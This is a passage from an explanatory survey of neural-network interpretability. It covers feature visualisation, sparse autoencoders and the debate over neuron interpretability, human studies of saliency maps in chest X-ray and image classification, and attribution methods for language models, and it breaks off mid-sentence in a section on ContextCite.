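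## What does feature visualisation show, and can it be trusted?

Feature visualisation may reveal that a network detects a hospital tag even without an X-ray that contains one, which a saliency map would need. The method builds an image that activates a chosen unit in the network. If that unit detects the tag, something like the tag may appear in the image, even if nobody thought to look for it.

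### Searching for the image

Training adjusts the weights to suit the images. Feature visualisation keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image. If *a*(*x*) is the unit's activation for image *x*, the aim is to find the image that maximises

*a*(*x*) − *λR*(*x*)

where *R* is a penalty on unnatural images and *λ* sets its strength. Researchers also call this activation maximisation. The search starts from random noise, computes the gradient of this quantity with respect to every pixel, moves each pixel slightly in the direction that increases it, and repeats.

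Without any constraint, feature visualisation usually produces an image full of noise and fine patterns that strongly activates the unit but looks like nothing recognisable. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) relate these patterns to the tiny alterations that can make a network misclassify a photograph. They think the patterns arise partly because layers that skip or merge neighbouring positions put checkerboard patterns into the gradient.

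One way to reduce noise is to penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, or to blur the image after each step. Suppose a unit computes 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ for two neighbouring pixels with values between 0 and 1. Without a penalty, the best image is (1, 0), with an activation of 2. With a penalty of 2(*x*₁ − *x*₂)², the best image is (1, 0.75), with an activation of 1.25. The penalty has removed most of the contrast that the unit detects. Olah and colleagues warn that blurring also discourages real edges.

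Another remedy is to shift, rotate and rescale the image at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive these small changes keep growing. Olah and colleagues used shifts of up to 16 pixels and rotations of up to five degrees. They also represented the image as a sum of waves instead of separate pixels, and rescaled the waves so that fine patterns grew more slowly. This made the pictures look much better and take shape sooner, though it was unclear whether it only sped up the search or also changed the result. Most of their images used both techniques and took 2,560 steps.

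The strongest constraint is an image generator, a second network trained to produce realistic images. The search adjusts the generator's input rather than the pixels. This gives the most lifelike pictures, but a viewer can't tell which details come from the network under study and which from the generator.

### DeepDream and the class of 2017

Olah and colleagues trace the idea to a 2009 paper by Erhan and colleagues, who used hardly any constraints. It became widely known in 2015 through DeepDream, which Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015), in *Inceptionism*, introduced on Google's research blog. DeepDream starts from a photograph and, instead of one unit's activation, increases the sum of the squares of all the activations in a layer:

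*h*₁² + *h*₂² + …

The gradient of this sum with respect to *h*ⱼ is 2*h*ⱼ, so a unit with an activation of 3 gets a push of 6, while a unit with an activation of 1 gets a push of 2. Whatever the layer already detects in the photograph grows stronger with each step, until a shape that faintly resembled a dog clearly looks like one. Google released the code in July 2015. *Deepdream prototypes* (2015), a series of images made with it, includes "pig-snails" and "puppy slugs". These images show what a layer tends to detect, but not what any single unit detects.

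For their 2017 article, Olah and colleagues visualised every feature map in GoogLeNet (also called Inception V1), an early version of Google's Inception network. The same method can visualise the network's outputs. They got better pictures by maximising a class's score than by maximising its probability, perhaps because the easiest way to raise a probability is often to lower the other classes' scores.

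### A unit in general, not one decision

A simpler way to study a unit is to find the photographs in the dataset that activate it most. Olah and colleagues argue that synthetic images can separate what activates a unit from what merely occurs alongside it. Photographs of dogs' eyes, for instance, usually show the rest of the face too, so they may not reveal whether a unit responds to the eye or to the whole face.

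A single synthetic image can be misleading. The image for one unit showed eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the unit detected the tops of dogs' heads. Olah and colleagues then generated several images at once, rewarding differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had upward curves, which suggested that the unit mainly responds to fur. Photographs that activated the unit broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon with a colour and texture similar to fur. However, rewarding differences can also cause errors, because it sometimes introduces unrelated details.

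A correct picture describes how a unit behaves in general. If the picture for a unit in an X-ray network shows a hospital tag, the unit may still have been inactive for a particular patient, or active without affecting the diagnosis.

### Can people use the pictures to predict a unit?

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed people two photographs and asked which one strongly activated a feature map in Inception V1. To help them choose, the researchers also showed them images that activated the feature map strongly and images that activated it very little. These were either synthetic images made with Olah's method or other photographs.

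In the first experiment, ten people answered correctly 82 percent of the time with synthetic images and 92 percent with photographs. Without any examples, they were close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. In a second experiment with 23 people, those who saw nine examples of each kind were right 72 percent of the time with synthetic images and 91 percent with photographs. Experts did no better than lay people, and feature maps chosen for their clear pictures gave only slightly better results than random ones.

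The photographs had an advantage because participants were also tested on photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that the test should use natural images because people want to understand how networks respond to them. But a person can match photographs without knowing what in them activates the unit. If a unit responds to grass, for example, a person could do well by looking for cows, since they often appear in photographs with grass.

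Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, therefore tested whether people could predict the effect of an intervention. They took two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a unit and covered a different part of each with a square. In one copy, the square lowered the activation as much as possible, and in the other as little as possible. The participants, 323 crowdworkers and two of the researchers, had to choose the copy that activated the unit more.

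The crowdworkers were right 67 percent of the time with synthetic images, 66 to 67 percent with photographs or other kinds of examples, and 60 percent with no examples. The two researchers did only slightly better. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered was right 63 percent of the time. The synthetic images thus helped a little, but there was no sign that they reveal causes better than photographs do. The squares all had the same size and shape, so synthetic images might still have an advantage for finer details.

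### Larger models and harder questions

Both experiments used Inception V1, a network from 2014. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated Borowski's task with nine networks, ranging in size from Inception V1, with 6.8 million weights, to one with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. More than 1,900 crowdworkers gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units, and the researchers kept the 76,000 that passed their quality checks.

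People answered correctly about 80 percent of the time when the examples were photographs, whatever the network. Synthetic images helped less for every network, and no network was easier to understand than Inception V1. Training a network to resist small harmful changes to its input made its synthetic images more useful, but photographs still worked better.

These results came from an easy version of the task, which used the photographs with the highest and lowest activations in the whole dataset. For two of the networks, the researchers also tried a harder version, in which the strongly activating photograph came from around the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. Accuracy fell sharply when the examples were photographs and was close to guessing when they were synthetic images, so people could predict little about a unit beyond its most extreme responses.

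The comparison between networks is less certain for synthetic images than for photographs. Researchers had developed the visualisation method mainly on Inception V1, and Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel could adjust only its most important settings for the other networks. They made no synthetic images for vision transformers because no generally accepted method existed. Zhu and Cangelosi have since proposed a method for both convolutional networks and vision transformers (*Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, 2025).

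### Are synthetic images processed like photographs?

A picture that explains how a network recognises cats should activate much the same units as photographs of cats do. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested this on Inception V1. They visualised the units in the last layer, each of which stands for one class, so it was clear what every picture should show. For each earlier layer, they calculated the rank correlation between the activations for two images, then compared three kinds of pair:

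score = (picture and photograph of the same class − photographs of different classes) ÷ (photographs of the same class − photographs of different classes)

If the three correlations in a layer were 0.35, 0.3 and 0.5, the score would be 0.05 ÷ 0.2 = 0.25. A score of 1 means the synthetic cat resembles a cat photograph as much as another cat photograph does. A score of 0 means the synthetic cat resembles a cat photograph no more than an aeroplane photograph does.

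The score was roughly 0 in the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how the network processes natural images. The low scores extended to middle layers that supposedly detect parts of objects. Differences in only the earliest layers might not have mattered, since a picture can have unusual colours and textures and still show a cat.

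Even a perfect picture of a cat detector might score below 1, because photographs of cats also have sofas and lawns in common, which the picture should leave out. This could explain part of the shortfall, but hardly a score near 0 across so many layers. The test does show that a synthetic image can activate the final unit by a largely different route from the one photographs take.

Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone who controls a network can make its visualisations misleading while barely changing its behaviour on ordinary images.

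### What the extremes leave open

Even a perfect search finds only the images with the highest and lowest activations. Consider two units that each look at two pixels with values between 0 and 1:

| Image | 0.9*x*₁ + 0.1*x*₂ | 0.1*x*₁ + 0.9*x*₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), the lowest | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1), the highest | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The two units have identical visualisations, with two bright pixels at one extreme and two dark ones at the other. But the first unit depends almost entirely on the first pixel, and the second unit on the second pixel. Someone who saw only the visualisations couldn't tell which unit would respond to (1, 0).

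Geirhos and colleagues prove a general version of this. Anyone who knows a unit's highest and lowest activations can guess the midpoint for every other image and never be wrong by more than half the range. For neural networks in general, no method of using the images that produce those two activations can guarantee a smaller error. No such method can even guarantee a correct answer about whether another image's activation is closer to the highest or the lowest.

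Feature visualisation is guaranteed to show how a unit responds to other images only if we already know something about the unit. If its activation is a linear function of a single number, the images that produce its lowest and highest activations determine all the activations in between. If its activation can change only slowly as the image changes, those two images can at least show whether another image's activation is closer to the minimum or the maximum.

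This result concerns the worst case, like the impossibility theorem for attribution, and real units may be more predictable. It also covers only the two extreme images, whereas a researcher can look at several varied pictures and at photographs with moderate activations. Borowski's participants predicted activations better than chance, though only for photographs near the extremes. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisation to suggest hypotheses, but not to confirm them.

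### Units with several meanings

Some units, called polysemantic, respond to things that seem unrelated. Olah and colleagues found one in Inception V1 that responded to cats, foxes and cars. Suppose cat faces can raise a unit's activation to 10 and car fronts to 9. A perfect search for the image that most activates the unit would return a cat, and a viewer couldn't tell from it that a car would activate the unit almost as strongly. Generating several different images may reveal the car, but nobody knows in advance how many are enough.

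The usual explanation for why a single unit responds to unrelated features has been superposition. The network has more features to represent than it has units, so it stores unrelated features in overlapping sets of units. On this view, a single unit is the wrong thing to visualise. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) makes this argument for language models.

A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that tries to separate the overlapping features. It turns a layer's activations *h* into a much longer list of numbers *z*, most of them zero, and then reconstructs *h* from that list:

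*z* = ReLU(*Wh* + *b*)
*ĥ* = *Dz* + *c*

Training adjusts *W*, *b*, *D* and *c* to minimise

|*h* − *ĥ*|² + *λ*(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + …)

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the second rewards using few features at a time. Suppose cat faces produce activations of (1, 1, 0) in a layer and car fronts produce (1, 0, 1). The first unit responds to both, but the autoencoder can learn a separate feature for each pattern. Anthropic split a layer of 512 neurons into as many as 131,072 features.

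One can visualise a feature by running the same search as before, but maximising *z*ⱼ instead of a unit's activation. One can also collect the natural images that activate the feature most, but *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) found that these often revealed little about features in early layers. Such a feature may be active in only one small patch of an image, so the paper shows the patches that activate it most strongly instead. Researchers also use these features for attribution in language models.

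Any such picture shows the autoencoder's version of the network, which may leave things out. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that replacing one layer's activations in a language model with an autoencoder's reconstruction usually made the model perform as badly as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

### Were the units clear all along?

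In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire challenged the older view, which he had helped to establish. He argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the classic examples of superposition. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, he now thinks the neuron that responded to both cats and cars detected a V shape they share. If so, the photographs seemed unrelated only because people sorted them by object rather than by shape.

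Cammarata blames flaws in Inception V1's design for the confusing units in its later layers. When he retrained the model with ordinary improvements, but no change in size or training data, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. In the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90 percent of neurons have one main job when he counts positive and negative activations separately. Another 7 percent or so have two related jobs. He warns that these figures depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what qualifies as a single job.

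He thinks most of the apparent mixing comes from neurons that expand to detect related things during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Such a neuron is easier to explain than an arbitrary mixture, but a single example of its strongest response could still leave out its other meanings.

A picture or text that shows only what activates a neuron can miss the neuron's effect on the model's output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic in November 2026, looks at both. It describes a neuron in a Llama model that is active for a question about a password-cracking tool and for one about the author of a Gospel. The inputs seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely, for John the Ripper and for John the Evangelist. An automated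 description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention John.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. This finding doesn't show that each neuron has one meaning, because a neuron could still contribute different concepts on different occasions.

Other evidence supports a return to neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a language model's computations can be described as sparsely using neurons as using autoencoder features. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay, had AI agents describe neurons in words. A second model could use the descriptions to write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens (words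 or pieces of words). This is a textual counterpart of feature visualisation, with the advantage that it tests whether the description is good enough to produce new examples. The researchers still found some polysemantic neurons.

*Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of leading models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measures how many neurons 23 open language models need for each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about 20 times as many as the smallest. Even if every neuron were easy to interpret, there would be more of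 them to understand for each prediction in a larger model.

For image networks, Cammarata's account also has to be reconciled with the 2023 human study, which found newer designs no easier to understand than Inception V1. The two use different standards. Cammarata examined neurons with improved tools and judged whether they made sense, while the study's crowdworkers had to predict activations from a few examples.

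How much a picture of a unit's extreme activations can explain depends partly on whether its weaker activations matter. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons in their language model had most of their influence when their activations were above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. If the same is true of image networks, a picture can be useful without explaining a unit's weak responses. But it would have to explain more than the very strongest ones, and in the 2023 study, people using synthetic images were already close to chance at the 99th percentile.

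## Do saliency maps help people judge a model?

Synthetic images helped people predict only a unit's strongest responses. Saliency maps have a more practical use. They often appear beside a model's answer to help people decide whether to trust it. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), a radiography study, participants were shown these maps to check whether the model had used the appropriate part of the image.

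Researchers judge a saliency map by testing whether it highlights what an expert would point to, helps people predict the model's answers, or helps them make better decisions. A map can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

Suppose a classifier labels any dog-like animal on snow a wolf. For a photograph of a husky on snow, a faithful saliency map highlights the snow. An expert would point to the animal, so the map doesn't match the expert's answer. But someone who has seen a few of these maps could predict that the classifier will get the next husky on snow wrong. A program that outlines the most prominent object in any photograph would match the expert perfectly, but its outline would stay the same if someone replaced the classifier. People shown that outline as an explanation could also wrongly conclude that the classifier recognises wolves by their bodies.

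### Where radiologists point

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compares seven saliency methods with radiologists. Two radiologists outlined the signs of ten conditions on X-rays from CheXpert, and three others marked the same X-rays to measure how closely experts agree. One measure was overlap, the area that both outlines cover divided by the area that either covers. If a map highlights 300 pixels, including all 100 pixels of a lesion, the overlap is one third. The other measure was the hit rate, the share of maps whose highest-scoring pixel lies inside the reference outline.

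Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven methods, but its overlap was still about a quarter lower than the second group's and its hit rate nearly 30 percent lower. The gap was widest for lung lesions, and more generally for signs that were small, irregular or present in several places. Grad-CAM's coarse grid would cause some of this gap even if the network used exactly the right pixels.

A low score can also come from the network. The network detected support devices such as tubes and pacemakers very well, with a ranking score of 0.969, but Grad-CAM's brightest point fell on the device only 36 percent of the time. The network may recognise these patients by something else in the X-ray, or Grad-CAM may have missed the evidence it used. Saporta and colleagues say they can't tell whether the model or the method is at fault.

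In *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods*, Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues (2021) tracked the eyes of five radiologists. On one measure, Grad-CAM matched their gaze about as well as the radiologists matched each other. But radiologists also look at places they then decide are healthy, so a map can match their gaze without identifying the evidence for a diagnosis.

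### Plausible maps of wrong answers

Saporta and colleagues' main comparison covered only conditions that the network had correctly detected, but doctors most need a warning when the network is wrong. In *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?*, Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026) examined 1,528 integrated gradients maps from three networks. They used VinDr-CXR, a set of Vietnamese X-rays on which radiologists had drawn boxes around abnormalities. Even when a network was right, on average no more than about 15 percent of the credit lay inside the boxes. When a network named the wrong disease, its map still put significantly more credit on real abnormalities than chance would, so a doctor could see a highlighted abnormality and accept the wrong name for it.

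Some maps also highlighted abnormalities that the network failed to report. For one network, the maps highlighted 51 percent of the abnormalities it missed, including every missed enlarged heart.

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested whether a computer could use the maps to detect errors. They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on X-rays from one American hospital, then tested them there, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47 and 66 percent of the findings that the networks reported were false alarms. For each map, the researchers calculated

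enrichment = share of the credit inside the chest ÷ share of the image that the chest covers

Enrichment is the chest's share of the saliency map's credit divided by its share of the image. If the chest covers 60 percent of the image and gets 90 percent of the credit, the enrichment is 1.5. For the convolutional network, typical values were between 1.55 and 1.67, whether the finding was right or wrong. At the training hospital, enrichment separated right from wrong findings no better than chance, with a ranking score of 0.484. In Hanoi it scored 0.618, which was lower than the 0.685 for the network's own confidence.

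In Hanoi, 56.6 percent of the convolutional network's reported findings were false. Keeping only the half in which the network was more confident lowered this to 42.1 percent, while keeping the half with the highest enrichment lowered it to 50.3 percent. At the training hospital, selecting by enrichment slightly raised the share of false findings, from 63.6 to 64.8 percent. An error detector that had learned how to use enrichment at the training hospital therefore did worse in Hanoi than one that ignored it. Chapagai and colleagues think much of the reversal came from differences in which findings the network reported at each hospital.

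The maps did change when the researchers randomised the network's final layer, so they depended on what it had learned. Chapagai and colleagues' explanation is that a confident false alarm also comes from strong evidence, which is usually in the chest too. A map can therefore accurately show the evidence behind a mistake and still look sensible. But no radiologist looked at the maps in this study, and enrichment is a crude measure. A map that highlighted the heart as evidence of a collapsed lung would have high enrichment, but a radiologist might object to it.

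### Predicting the model's answers

In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues asked 64 people with technical backgrounds to predict whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. Before each prediction, participants studied 12 similar photographs and the network's outputs for them. Half of the participants also saw saliency maps of these examples, made with layer-wise relevance propagation.

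Participants who saw saliency maps predicted the network's output correctly 60.7 percent of the time, compared with 55.1 percent for those who didn't. The difference was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.045). Across all participants, 79 percent of predictions were right when the network had correctly found the animal. Accuracy fell to 47 percent when the network had detected an animal that wasn't there and 37 percent when it had missed one, both below the 50 percent expected from guessing. People expected the network to be right in 67 percent of cases, but the researchers had chosen photographs on which it was right only 43 percent of the time.

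The maps had a larger effect on what people believed about the network. Participants listed the features they thought it used. Among people who saw maps, 84 percent of the listed features were things a map can highlight, such as ears and legs, compared with 55 percent among people who didn't. For horses, people with maps mentioned the background and colour less often. The researchers warn that maps may draw attention away from properties such as contrast, which have no particular location.

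Maps helped much more in some of the experiments in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021). The researchers recruited 1,150 crowdworkers and analysed the answers of about 240 for each of three tasks. One task used a classifier that told huskies from wolves by the background, as in the example above. Another used a classifier that sorted leaves from two plant families with similar shapes. The third used an ordinary ImageNet network that often confused kit foxes with red foxes. In the animal tasks, the network misclassified about half of the photographs, so recognising the animals did little to help people predict its answers.

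In each of three rounds, participants studied five photographs with the network's answers, then predicted its answers to seven new ones. They saw maps only while studying. The table gives some groups' average accuracy over the three tests. The unrelated map highlighted eye-catching parts of the photograph without using the classifier.

| Shown while studying | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
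| No map | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Unrelated map | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Gradient | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |

Grad-CAM raised accuracy by 21 percentage points in the husky task. The unrelated map did not help, so the improvement came from what Grad-CAM showed rather than from closer attention to the photographs. The gradient helped little in the husky task but was among the best methods in the leaf task. No method helped significantly in the fox task.

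Deletion scores did not predict which maps would be useful, and some of the least useful methods had the best scores. Colin and colleagues suspect that the fox maps failed because they showed people where to look but not what to look for. Snow is easy to recognise once a map highlights it, whereas a highlighted fox's ear is as ambiguous as the robin's breast in the earlier example. Across methods and tasks, maps were less useful when the regions they highlighted in the two classes looked more alike. But there were only three tasks, so the fox task may have been difficult for other reasons.

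*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and LIME in a study with 166 participants, mostly computing graduates. For each of 12 classes, participants saw three photographs with their saliency maps, estimated how often the network got that class right, and predicted which of six other photographs it would classify correctly.

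The estimates were off by an average of 18.1 percentage points with Grad-CAM, 20.3 with guided backpropagation and 21.3 with LIME. People using Grad-CAM made wrong predictions about 37 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for LIME. These differences are small, and because every group saw maps, the study can't show that any of the maps was better than having no map. Trust and satisfaction were about the same in all three groups, so people's opinions of the maps did not show which ones helped most.

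Guided backpropagation scored best on four of seven automatic measures, including deletion, even though its maps hardly depend on which class they are meant to explain. Better scores on some measures were even associated with lower accuracy among people. For LIME, for example, people's estimates were worse when the maps had better insertion scores.

### Accepting or rejecting an answer

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 lay participants to decide whether a network's label for a photograph was correct. All of them saw the photograph, the label and the network's confidence. Some also saw a heatmap from Grad-CAM or from extremal perturbation, which searches for a small set of pixels that gives the label a high score. Others saw a heatmap from a program that, like the outline program in the earlier example, finds the most prominent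 object without using the classifier. Another group saw the three most similar training photographs with the same label.

| Shown with the label and confidence | Everyday ImageNet classes | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Prominent object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

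The three heatmaps did not differ significantly on the everyday classes. On dog breeds, extremal perturbation and the similar photographs made people significantly worse at judging the network. These results come from a deliberately difficult set of images. The network was wrong about two thirds of them, and half of those errors occurred because the researchers had altered the photographs to fool it.

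Nguyen and colleagues also estimated how people would do on unaltered photographs with the classifier's usual share of mistakes. For the everyday classes, a computer that accepted every label above a fixed confidence was right 80.8 percent of the time. People who saw only the confidence reached 84.8 percent, and people with heatmaps reached up to 88.8 percent. But the heatmap that did not depend on the classifier also produced some of this improvement, because people who used it rejected more labels, which helped them catch the network's mistakes. Better decisions therefore don't prove that a heatmap explained anything. For dog breeds, people with heatmaps did worse than the computer alone, while people with similar photographs did slightly better than the computer, at 82.9 percent.

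### Clinicians and a biased model

A randomised trial tested whether image explanations keep clinicians from being misled by a biased model. The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. They read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive lung disease. They were right 73.0 percent of the time on two cases without AI. They then saw six cases with a model's predictions, and in three of these the model was deliberately biased. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw explanations of the predictions.

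| Model | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, clinicians who saw explanations did 2.3 points better than those who didn't, but the difference was not statistically significant (95 percent confidence interval, 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better). The trial therefore doesn't rule out an effect, but even a 7.2-point improvement would leave more than a third of the harm from the biased model.

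According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations explicitly showed that the biased models were using irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians may not have recognised this, because highlighting a bone doesn't show that the model is using its density. Or they may have noticed the odd highlight and followed the model anyway.

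Later clinical evidence is mixed, and much of it is weak. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, rated only eight studies (15.7 percent) as having a low risk of bias. In one of those eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 percent when they saw an AI prediction. It rose to 88.5 percent when they also saw a SmoothGrad map, but this further gain was not statistically significant.

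*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026) reports a much more positive result. When three radiologists read 912 lung images with Grad-CAM maps, their accuracy rose from 96.7 to 99.9 percent and their reading time fell by about a quarter. But they had already read every image once without the maps, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the images again.

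Maps might still help by making people less confident in wrong answers. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* (2025), participants diagnosed genetic syndromes from photographs of faces. When the AI was wrong, their confidence fell by an average of 0.154 with maps and 0.056 without them, and it also rose more with maps when the AI was right. However, the uncertainty was large, and accuracy followed a similar pattern in both groups.

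### When the map isn't the problem

The vignette trial is not evidence that its explanations were unfaithful. If they correctly pointed to bone density, a more faithful map would have shown the same thing, and clinicians would still have had to interpret it and overrule the model. The fox experiment is harder to interpret. People could have failed because the maps were wrong, or because the maps were correct but left out what people needed.

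Researchers could separate these causes by first changing the suspected feature in the image to confirm that the model relies on it. They could then show one group a saliency map and tell another group what the model relies on. If only the second group corrects the model's errors, the map is either inaccurate or too hard to interpret, and the test with the changed images can help show which. If neither group corrects them, improving the map is unlikely to help.

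## Do these methods work on language models?

Most of the methods described so far also work on text. A researcher can calculate the gradient of a language model's output with respect to a word, or delete the word and run the model again. The main difference is that an image classifier gives one set of scores per image, whereas a language model writes its answer one token at a time, and each token has its own explanation.

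### The model's own words as inputs

To write a token, a language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, given the prompt and everything it has written so far. Explaining each token of a 100-token answer to a 1,000-token prompt therefore produces 100,000 scores, one for each pair of prompt token and answer token. To explain a whole sentence, researchers can add up the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities and explain the total.

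The tokens the model has already written are inputs too. Suppose a timetable in the prompt says that a train leaves at 9:40 and takes 35 minutes. The model first writes "9:40 plus 35 minutes is 10:15" and then "You will arrive at 10:15". A faithful saliency map may attribute the last sentence mostly to the model's own working. If someone deletes the timetable but leaves the working, the last sentence may not change, even though the arrival time originally came from the timetable.

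A method called CAGE traces credit back through the earlier words. Suppose 80 percent of the credit for the last sentence goes to the working and 20 percent to the user's question, while 90 percent of the credit for the working goes to the timetable and 10 percent to the question. The timetable's share of the credit for the last sentence is then 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and the question's is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) tested CAGE on two small models and two sets of questions, using measures based on altering the prompt. CAGE did better than the direct scores alone in all 40 comparisons, by an average of 11 percent. But errors also pass along the chain, so a wrong score for the working would distort the timetable's share.

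### Do attention weights explain an answer?

Language models offer something that looks like a ready-made saliency map. An attention head gives each word it can draw on a weight *α*, with the weights adding up to 1, and combines the words' value vectors *v*:

output = *α*₁*v*₁ + *α*₂*v*₂ + …

A large attention weight on a word may not mean that the word mattered to the prediction. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this on a range of language tasks. They found that the weights were often uncorrelated with importance scores based on gradients, and that very different weights could give the same prediction.

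The formula allows both results. If the weights are 0.9 and 0.1 and the values are 0 and 10, the output is 1, and all of it comes from the word with the smaller weight. If both values are 3, the output is 3 whatever the weights are. The disagreement with gradients is weaker evidence, because gradients measure only the response to tiny changes and could themselves be the wrong standard.

*Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) replied that whether attention is an explanation depends on what one means by "explanation", and proposed four tests. The first replaces the learned weights with equal ones, because a task that a model can do equally well without learned attention is a poor test of attention. The second measures how much the weights vary between training runs. The third trains a complete model to use different weights while making similar predictions, instead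 of altering the weights one prediction at a time. The fourth puts frozen weights from a trained model into a simpler model. Even when Wiegreffe and Pinter could reliably find alternative weights, those weights did poorly in the simpler model. They concluded that the earlier work had not shown that attention is useless as an explanation.

Their last test has the same limitation as a probe. If the attention weights help a second model, they contain information about which words matter for the task, but the first model's answer may still have depended on other words. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) argues that anyone who wants faithful scores for words should use saliency methods, which researchers designed for that purpose.

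Both sides studied recurrent networks, which read a text in order, so the numbers stored for one word already contain information about others. Current models are transformers with many attention heads in many layers, and each layer mixes information from different words further. A large attention weight in a late layer therefore points to a position in the text, but the information stored there may have come from other positions.

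### Passing credit back through a transformer

Layer-wise relevance propagation can trace that information back to the original words. It divides the output score into shares that add up to the full score at every layer. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early versions for transformers applied the method's rules only inside the attention blocks and left out the layers between them.

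Gradient times input counts credit twice in attention, which multiplies a weight by a value, both of which depend on the input. If the weight is 0.5 and the value is 4, their product is 2, but the method gives each of them a credit of 2, for a total of 4. AttnLRP (Achtibat et al., 2024) halves each credit to 1, so the total matches the product. The value's share goes back to the word that supplied the information, and the weight's share goes to the words that made the head attend to it. Where a layer applies a nonlinear function to a single number, AttnLRP passes all the credit through unchanged.

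*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) gives an efficient way to do the calculation. The score for each input is

score = input × modified gradient

where the modifications are small changes to the backward pass at the attention, normalisation and curve steps. It takes one backward pass per explained output, however long the prompt is.

Halving makes the credit depend on the order of multiplication. If a network multiplies three numbers whose product is 8, starting with the first two, the third gets a credit of 4 and the others get 2 each. If it starts with the last two, the first number gets 4 instead. The function is the same either way, so the rule violates implementation invariance, as DeepLIFT does. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that versions for transformers also lacked a way to give credit to a word's position, which distinguishes "dog bites man" from "man bites dog".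 *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) examines the gap between the propagated scores and the effect of removing an input. Because of that gap, a developer should delete the highest-ranked words and run the model again before relying on the scores.

### Removing sentences from the prompt

Deleting a sentence usually leaves text that a language model can process normally, so strange inputs are less of a problem than when grey squares cover parts of a photograph. The remaining text can still be strange, for example if the deleted sentence introduced a person whom the next one calls "she".

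Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, use deletion to find the sentences that led a model to make a statement. They delete random selections of sentences, with each sentence as likely to stay as to go, and record the probability *p* that the model would still write exactly the same statement. They convert it to ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which has no upper or lower limit, and fit a linear model to the results:

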